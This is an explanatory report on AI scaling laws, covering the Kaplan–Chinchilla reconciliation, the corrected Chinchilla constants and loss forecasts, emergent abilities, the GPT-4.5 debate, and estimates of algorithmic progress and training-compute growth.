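Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Ideally, the smallest models would have stopped training before that, so they needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This made small models seem to need a lot of data, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with model size. The tuning in the last row fixed a related problem. Kaplan's models updated their parameters once every half a million tokens or so, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates.

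*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan's leaving embedding parameters out of the count. The paper used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes and counted their parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute came out between 0.74 and 0.78, although the Chinchilla formula implies about 0.5. The paper also reports training five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

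The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the network that matter mainly in small models. According to both, learning-rate decay was not the main cause. The most worrying detail for forecasting is that the power law fitted small models closely yet was misleading about large ones. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's set-up, the fitted power law explained at least 99.8 percent of the variation in the best model size.

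### The correction to Chinchilla

Chinchilla's third method had an error of its own. Its formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text it was trained on.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods give about 20. DeepMind had not released the data, so the group at Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

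Their new fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. One cause of the discrepancy was rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and this alone raises the third term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The larger problem was that the fitting software averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead researchers on the original study confirmed this.

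The same fault explained some strangely precise results. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 training runs.

| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

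The correction supports the advice to scale model size and training data together. It also raises the estimate of irreducible loss, which leaves less room for improvement.

### What 100 times the compute buys

We can apply the corrected formula to Chinchilla itself, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹². The losses use natural logarithms.

N^0.3478 ≈ 5,915  
D^0.3658 ≈ 27,740  
L = 1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2085.43/27,740  
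L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Multiplying both N and D by ten takes 100 times the compute. It divides the second term by 10^0.3478 ≈ 2.23 and the third by 10^0.3658 ≈ 2.32:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.886

The loss falls by 0.088, or 4.4 percent, and the perplexity per token falls from 7.2 to 6.6. With the original constants, the predicted fall in loss is 0.115, so the correction makes the predicted fall about a quarter smaller.

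| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.173 | 8.8 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 6.6 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | 6.3 |

Each row uses 100 times the compute of the row above, but the loss falls by 0.20, then 0.09, then 0.04. In the formula, each 100-fold increase in compute cuts the gap between the loss and E by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction gets smaller. Halving the gap takes about 49 times the compute. If a run costs $1 million, a run with half the gap costs about $49 million at the same prices, and one with a quarter of the gap costs about $2.4 billion. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 already included these diminishing returns to pretraining.

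The lower three rows are extrapolations and need caution, because no model in the fit had more than 16 billion parameters. The estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the drop from the second row to the third. It applies only to one text collection and one way of dividing text into tokens.

### Later tests of the formulas

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the Chinchilla advice on dividing compute after these criticisms and found that it held up. That advice is therefore better supported than any exact prediction of loss.

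*Skaling* (2026) shows how far predictions can differ between formulas that fit the same experiments well. It combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies. In Chinchilla's formula, model size and data reduce the loss independently, while in the Kaplan study's combined formula, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* restores a dependence of this kind and compares the resulting formula with Chinchilla's on a collection of training runs called Farseer.

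When fitted to all the runs, Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss and the new formula explained 99.8 percent. Their errors far outside the fitted range were also close, at 2.46 and 2.32 on the same scale. When the researchers used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, Chinchilla's error far outside the range rose to 9.82, while the new formula's fell to 1.57. The choice of formula therefore mattered more when the runs covered the range of model sizes and data less completely, as is usual for developers who want to avoid expensive runs.

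*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a case of what statisticians call the "Rashomon effect", in which several different models explain the same data about equally well. It cites another 2026 study that reports systematic biases in Chinchilla's valley method, which fits a parabola to each valley. Forecasts a factor of ten beyond the data may hold up despite such disagreements, but those a factor of 10,000 beyond it are much less secure.

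### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known real forecast from a scaling law came from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. It fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

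This is strong evidence that loss can be extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 when the methods stay the same. However, it is the developer's own account of a single success, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the compute or the model size.

Loss is of little direct interest to most users, so OpenAI also tried to predict a practical ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

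−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The GPT-4 Technical Report set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and used smaller models' results to predict GPT-4's pass rate on each group. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so the small models must solve every problem at least occasionally. It therefore cannot forecast an ability that small models lack completely.

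Other results were harder to foresee. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI reported no advance prediction for exams.

### From loss to test scores

A small fall in loss can accompany a large rise in benchmark scores. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher scored 60.0 percent on MMLU and Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent. The comparison is rough because they also changed the training algorithm, but it shows why a predicted 4.4 percent fall in loss for 100 times the compute need not be trivial.

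The gain was uneven across subjects. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 and worse in four, including college mathematics, where the score fell from 37 to 32 percent. A scaling law for average loss cannot predict these differences between subjects.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines a further complication with multiple-choice tests. Pretraining raises the probability of the correct answer, but the score depends on whether that answer is more likely than the wrong ones on the list. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, researchers also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong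 options change.

When predicting a model's test score, it helps to predict its loss first. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* describes a method that uses small models to predict a larger model's loss on a test's answers, then converts that loss into a score. For two larger models, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tests, including MMLU, and off by an average of 4 points across all the tests. That average error is small enough for planning a training run, but it is more than half of the MMLU gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

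### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models scored at chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If many important abilities are like this, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do. The Kaplan study had raised the same possibility, and compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth while the technologies behind it change completely.

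Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the probability of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power:

| Correct per token | All ten correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement looked gradual.

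This reply weakens the claim that abilities appear without any earlier sign. The jumps still matter, because a nearly correct sum or a program that almost runs may be useless. Someone who follows only the usual scores would still be surprised by them. To foresee them, a person would need a finer measure and would need to know how it relates to success at the whole task.

Later work suggests that this is sometimes possible. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses about 100 public models instead of training new ones. It summarises each model's test results in a few underlying scores, and assumes that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these scores. Several supposedly emergent abilities then follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from small models.

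An S-curve is easier to extend once scores have begun to rise, because forecasters can then estimate its steepness and midpoint. While all models still score at chance level, very different curves fit the data equally well, so the date of the rise stays uncertain. People who ask when a system will first be able to do a whole job are often in this position.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large pretrained model, in February 2025, and it disappointed many observers. Transformer, an AI news site, summed up the debate that autumn in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times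 as much as the one before.

Sceptics took this as a sign that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. The release followed months of reports that developers were getting disappointing results from such runs. xAI's Grok 4 gave the sceptics' view some support, since it was not clearly better than smaller rival models despite a very large training effort.

The other reading is that developers paused because chips were scarce and they had found a method that needed less compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users. Reasoning training gave comparable improvements for a small fraction of the compute. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer,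 wrote that pretraining was not dead but on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

The evidence favours the second reading as an account of the scaling laws themselves. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.5's loss was higher than predicted by the formulas, which always predicted small falls in loss for large increases in compute. A smaller model with better data and post-training can also beat a larger one at programming without any break in the curve. Hestness and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that better methods lowered the curve without changing its slope.

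The sceptics had a stronger case about how to spend money. In 2025, adding compute to reasoning training apparently improved models more than adding the same amount to pretraining, and OpenAI acted accordingly. That balance can shift again as reasoning training gets more expensive. The Transformer article reports that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and that You did not expect a new run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. GPT-6 Astra's high test scores in 2026 do not settle the question, because they reflect both pretraining and the training that followed it.

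## How much progress came from computing power, algorithms and data

Scaling experiments hold methods fixed, but developers changed many things at once. Between 2012 and 2023 they replaced LSTMs with Transformers, improved training settings, cleaned up the data and used far more compute. Progress could continue on existing hardware if most of it came from better methods or data, but if most of it came from compute, it will last only as long as somebody pays for larger training runs.

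### Compute-equivalent gain

To put methods and hardware on one scale, researchers convert a new method into the compute it saves:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

C_old and C_new are the amounts of training compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same loss or test score. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is C_old/C_new = 4. When gains accumulate at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed performance halves at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is called the halving time.

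Nobody can observe the combined gain from all new methods, so most estimates calculate it by subtraction. Researchers take the total improvement, subtract the gain a scaling law predicts from extra compute, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes the effect of better data and any error in the scaling law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra inputs do not explain.

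### An estimate from 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected results on WikiText and Penn Treebank from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. This left 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, with all the information they needed. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods stretch the parameters and the data. If b is 0.7, a text does the work of one twice as long after a year, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up:

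halving time in years = ln 2 / (a + b)

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months. The pooled versions gave 7.5, which they summarise as about 8 months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their March 2024 preprint had a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version has a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a gain of between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

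Even the slow end of that range compares well with progress in other software. Ho and colleagues cite a study of programs for mixed-integer optimisation, a kind of planning problem. Better methods made these programs about 50 times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020, which means their speed doubled every three and a half years.

The central estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 6 / (6 + 4.3), or 58 percent, of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No two models in their data show even a 10,000-fold saving in compute, although such a pair would be hard to find because there were so few large models early on. Methods and scale also tended to improve together, which makes their effects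 hard to separate with any formula.

### Dividing the credit for lower loss

Ho and colleagues also divided the fall in loss itself between its causes. Each cause's share depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose an old model has a loss of 5.0, which would fall to 4.0 with more compute alone, 4.5 with better methods alone, and 3.8 with both. If compute is counted first, it gets credit for 1.0 of the fall and methods get 0.2. If methods are counted first, they get 0.5 and compute gets 0.7. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, averages over the possible orders. In this example, compute gets 0.85 and methods 0.35, or 71 and 29 percent of the fall.

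The table shows three of the comparisons that Ho and colleagues made this way.

| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues credit scaling with 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and methods with 5 to 40 percent. The share for methods is smaller in the later comparisons. They found no clear slowdown in the improvement of methods after 2018, and think the share more likely fell because developers increased compute so much faster.

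### Developers with unequal methods

Under the formula, every developer has the same methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers clearly have better methods than others, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

The resulting error can make the estimate of progress in methods too low or too high. It is too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most data, because the formula then attributes part of the methods' effect to the data. It is too high if good methods let developers stay ahead with less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. When the true rate was 45 percent a year, the formula gave 16.5 percent if data and the quality of methods had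 a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent if the correlation was −0.5.

Whitfill's evidence on the size of the error is the exponent β, which says how much loss falls as data grows. Controlled experiments, in which methods stay fixed, put it at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. Suppose better methods reduce the data term of the loss by about 4 percent a year. The equivalent growth in data is

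e^(0.04/0.04) ≈ 2.7 times a year if β = 0.04  
e^(0.04/0.37) ≈ 1.1 times a year if β = 0.37

Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the rate may be overstated about ninefold. If so, the 8-month halving time would become six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

The two exponents are not directly comparable, however. Ho and colleagues mostly set the irreducible loss to zero, which makes the fitted exponents smaller. The Kaplan formulas also left it out, and their data exponent was only 0.095. Ho and colleagues report that including irreducible loss made no practical difference to their halving times. Whitfill also accepts that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides unequal developers. The factor of nine is therefore weakly supported, but a large error in either direction remains possible.

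*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same level of ability. Over the period it covers, improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

### Testing components one at a time

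Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher sets both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of 200). They were therefore comparing very weak models.

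| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal signals for token position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

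The complete modern Transformer had a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in its own time because the parts around it no longer suit it. If so, tests of single components would exaggerate what each contributed.

They took estimates from other studies for three improvements they could not easily test: about 2 times for the mixture-of-experts design, 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better division of text into tokens. In a mixture-of-experts design, each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. With all three included, the total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76, far below 22,000.

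### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by the size of the models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs over a range of sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)  
LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4. The scaling exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9. This gain is scale-dependent, whereas a scale-independent change saves the same fraction of compute at every size. The improvements to the Transformer since 2017 looked close to scale-independent,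 since an old-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one.

This need not contradict Hestness and colleagues, who found no such change in slope, because they compared two recurrent networks.

Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens also became more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from the Chinchilla formula, without training models to test it, and assumed that developers had followed each rule in turn. With Chinchilla's original constants, they got a 3.7-fold gain at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that budget, the Kaplan rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, rebalancing them gives about a 2.4-fold gain.

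At the same budget, the pieces combine as follows:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 (3,360 before rounding)

The factor of 352 comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, and the factor of 2.6 covers the scale-independent improvements, including mixture of experts. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms. The two changes behind the factors of 352 and 3.7 account for log(352 × 3.7) / log 3,360 = 88 percent of the reconstructed progress. The gain from mixture of experts, counted here as scale-independent, may also grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of it, one that puts the gain at 7 times for 10²² FLOP and one that puts it at 20 times for 10²⁰. In both, the gain rises with compute.

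The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation from very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest LSTM used about half that. The extrapolation assumes that the curves hold for roughly another 100,000-fold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

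The close fit of the curves is weak evidence that they hold for larger models, because the power law in Porian and colleagues' replication of Kaplan's experiment also fitted small models almost perfectly but gave misleading predictions for large ones. The comparison also favors the Transformer, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale it and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Melis and colleagues showed how much an old design can gain from proper tuning, and a better-tuned LSTM would reduce the Transformer's estimated gain of 352. Ho and colleagues' statistical method gives a gain of only 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5, but their formula left little room for the gain to grow with scale.

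There is fairly good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range of the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the paper as conclusive proof that past progress favoured large scales, but the runs were too small to prove that.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

Algorithmic progress is hard to summarize as a single yearly rate when the gain from an algorithm depends on scale. If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018, kept the method fixed and quadrupled compute every year, each new model would beat an LSTM by a larger factor than the last. Measuring progress against LSTMs would then show steady algorithmic improvement, even though the algorithm had not changed since 2018.

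Gundlach and colleagues calculate this gain for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Forecasting how much next year's methods will improve on today's therefore requires a current baseline, and the long historical series uses an old one.

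### Better data

None of these figures properly separates better methods from better data. Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether a gain came from cleaner text or from a network that learns more from the same text. Gundlach and colleagues used one collection of web text throughout, so they did not measure the effect of better data.

In September 2026, researchers reported an experiment designed to separate the effects of better training recipes and better data. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier had selected useful pages. Loss does not allow a fair comparison between models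 trained on different texts, so the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest to the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while switching from the oldest to the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

When both changed together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is well below the 44 times that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, they overlap a good deal, as Gundlach and colleagues' components did.

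GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and there are reasons to expect a different balance at that size. Poor text does less harm to a large model, which has more capacity to spare, and Forethought cites a paper which finds that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. Many changes to training recipes are meant to stop large runs from failing, so they do not help small runs that would have succeeded anyway. The tests also favour educational prose, and The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse on them than the older OpenWebText.

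The experiment also leaves out the kinds of data on which developers now spend most heavily. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 231-model study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and thinks that better data explains most of the recent gains. He points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a fairly similar design. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over six years, which changes in design can hardly explain. Meanwhile, developers pay billions of dollars for expert-written examples and practice tasks.

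Developers also use large models to write training text for smaller ones, or train the small model to imitate the large one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it gives no similar saving to a developer who wants to surpass the best model available.

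### Estimates for recent models

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability now falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. This is much faster than the 2024 estimate of 2.8 times a year, partly because it includes post-training. He estimates that early reasoning models improved compute efficiency about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. He does not claim much precision.

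Some of the studies behind the guess look for newer models that match an older one's test scores with less compute. Such pairs are rare and can give absurd results. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 5¹²-fold efficiency gain per year. The estimate also depends on the target score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study of image recognition, found that the compute needed to get 60 percent of images right halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to get 88 percent right halved every 0.7 months.

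Other studies fit a formula to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, puts many tests on a common scale of ability. According to his review, its main method gave a gain of 6 times a year, and two alternatives gave 10 and 20. The paper had too little data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a much lower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that improvements to the learning method itself, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes the 8-month halving time mainly to scale dependence, based on work by Gundlach and colleagues.

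Byrnes also suspects that some insiders count the same gain twice when they estimate how fast methods are improving. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them cut the share of their capacity in use from 60 to 40 percent. If engineers then restore it to 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods. But this only gives the developer the full benefit of the new chips, which the growth in compute already includes.

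As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The cost halved every nine months, a rate similar to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but it includes savings from hardware as well as from algorithms and data. Byrnes suggests a split of 6 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running it more efficiently, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40 times, or 1.7 times a year, close to the 1.57 from the experiment on recipes and data. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the split is a guess by someone who says he has never trained a language model, and both figures start from GPT-2.

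### What happens if compute stops growing

The table shows what each yearly rate would give over five years at a fixed level of training compute, if the rate did not depend on scale.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 100,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 180 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 41 |
| Experiment on recipes and data | 1.57 | 9.5 |
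| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, learning methods only | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that methods improve with time, so the compute needed to reach a given loss would keep halving every 8 months even if nobody built another data centre.

By Gundlach and colleagues' account, most of the 2.1 would disappear if compute had stayed at its 2017 level. The Transformer's advantage would have stopped growing, and the Chinchilla correction saves almost nothing in runs that small. The factor of 2.6 from scale-independent changes would remain, which works out at 17 percent a year between 2017 and 2023. New designs as important as the Transformer could still appear, but researchers might overlook them if the benefit shows only in large runs.

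*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which ability equals compute multiplied by either the quality of methods or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100 and methods at 40, ability is 4,000. Improving methods to 100 raises ability to 10,000, but further improvements have no effect until compute grows.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new methods worth using, past progress gives little evidence of how many remain to be found at today's level, which is far above that of 2017. Researchers with a fixed but very large amount of compute might find more of them than the historical rate would lead us to expect.

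Data improvements depend less obviously on larger training runs. Filtering can only select from existing text, so its gains should run out, but developers can keep paying for new examples and practice tasks. Ho observes that models improved in the year before his review although training compute grew little, and he thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent methods do. He still expects limited compute to hold back progress in methods. His observation covers only one year, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to be sure how much total training compute grew.

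## How fast computing power, data and spending have grown

Developers have increased training compute several-fold in most years since 2012, though it grew little in the year before Ho's review. They have also used far more text and spent far more money. Outsiders can estimate all three inputs from public records and work out roughly when each will reach a limit.

### Training compute since 2012

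OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, provided an early data series on compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, needed 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year.

OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. It could count a network's operations, or it could multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use, which it usually assumed to be a third. For AlexNet, the two methods give:

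1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP  
2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 2 × 3 in the first line is the 6 in the formula C = 6ND. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3, which is close enough for a series that spans a factor of 300,000.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used, and found slower growth. From late 2015, large companies began training a separate group of systems with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. OpenAI's series started with ordinary systems and ended with these larger ones, so its trend line was steeper than that of either group. Sevilla and colleagues say they first sorted systems into the two groups by intuition, and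 the large group has only 16 members.

| Series | Period | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21 (17 to 29) | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | about 10× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |
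| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 | 5× |

Compute growth fell short of OpenAI's forecast rate almost immediately. That rate implied roughly 500-fold growth in the two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Alex Lyzhov, whose comparison Sevilla and colleagues cite, found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Growth then picked up again. The fivefold rate in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run whose size Epoch knows is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3's parameter and token counts imply about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the record grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or by a factor of 4.2 a year.

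### Estimates for undisclosed models

OpenAI never published the compute for GPT-4, so outsiders rely on the second method. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Assuming the leak is accurate, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if OpenAI used a third of the chips' capacity, and about 3.2 × 10²⁵ if it used half.

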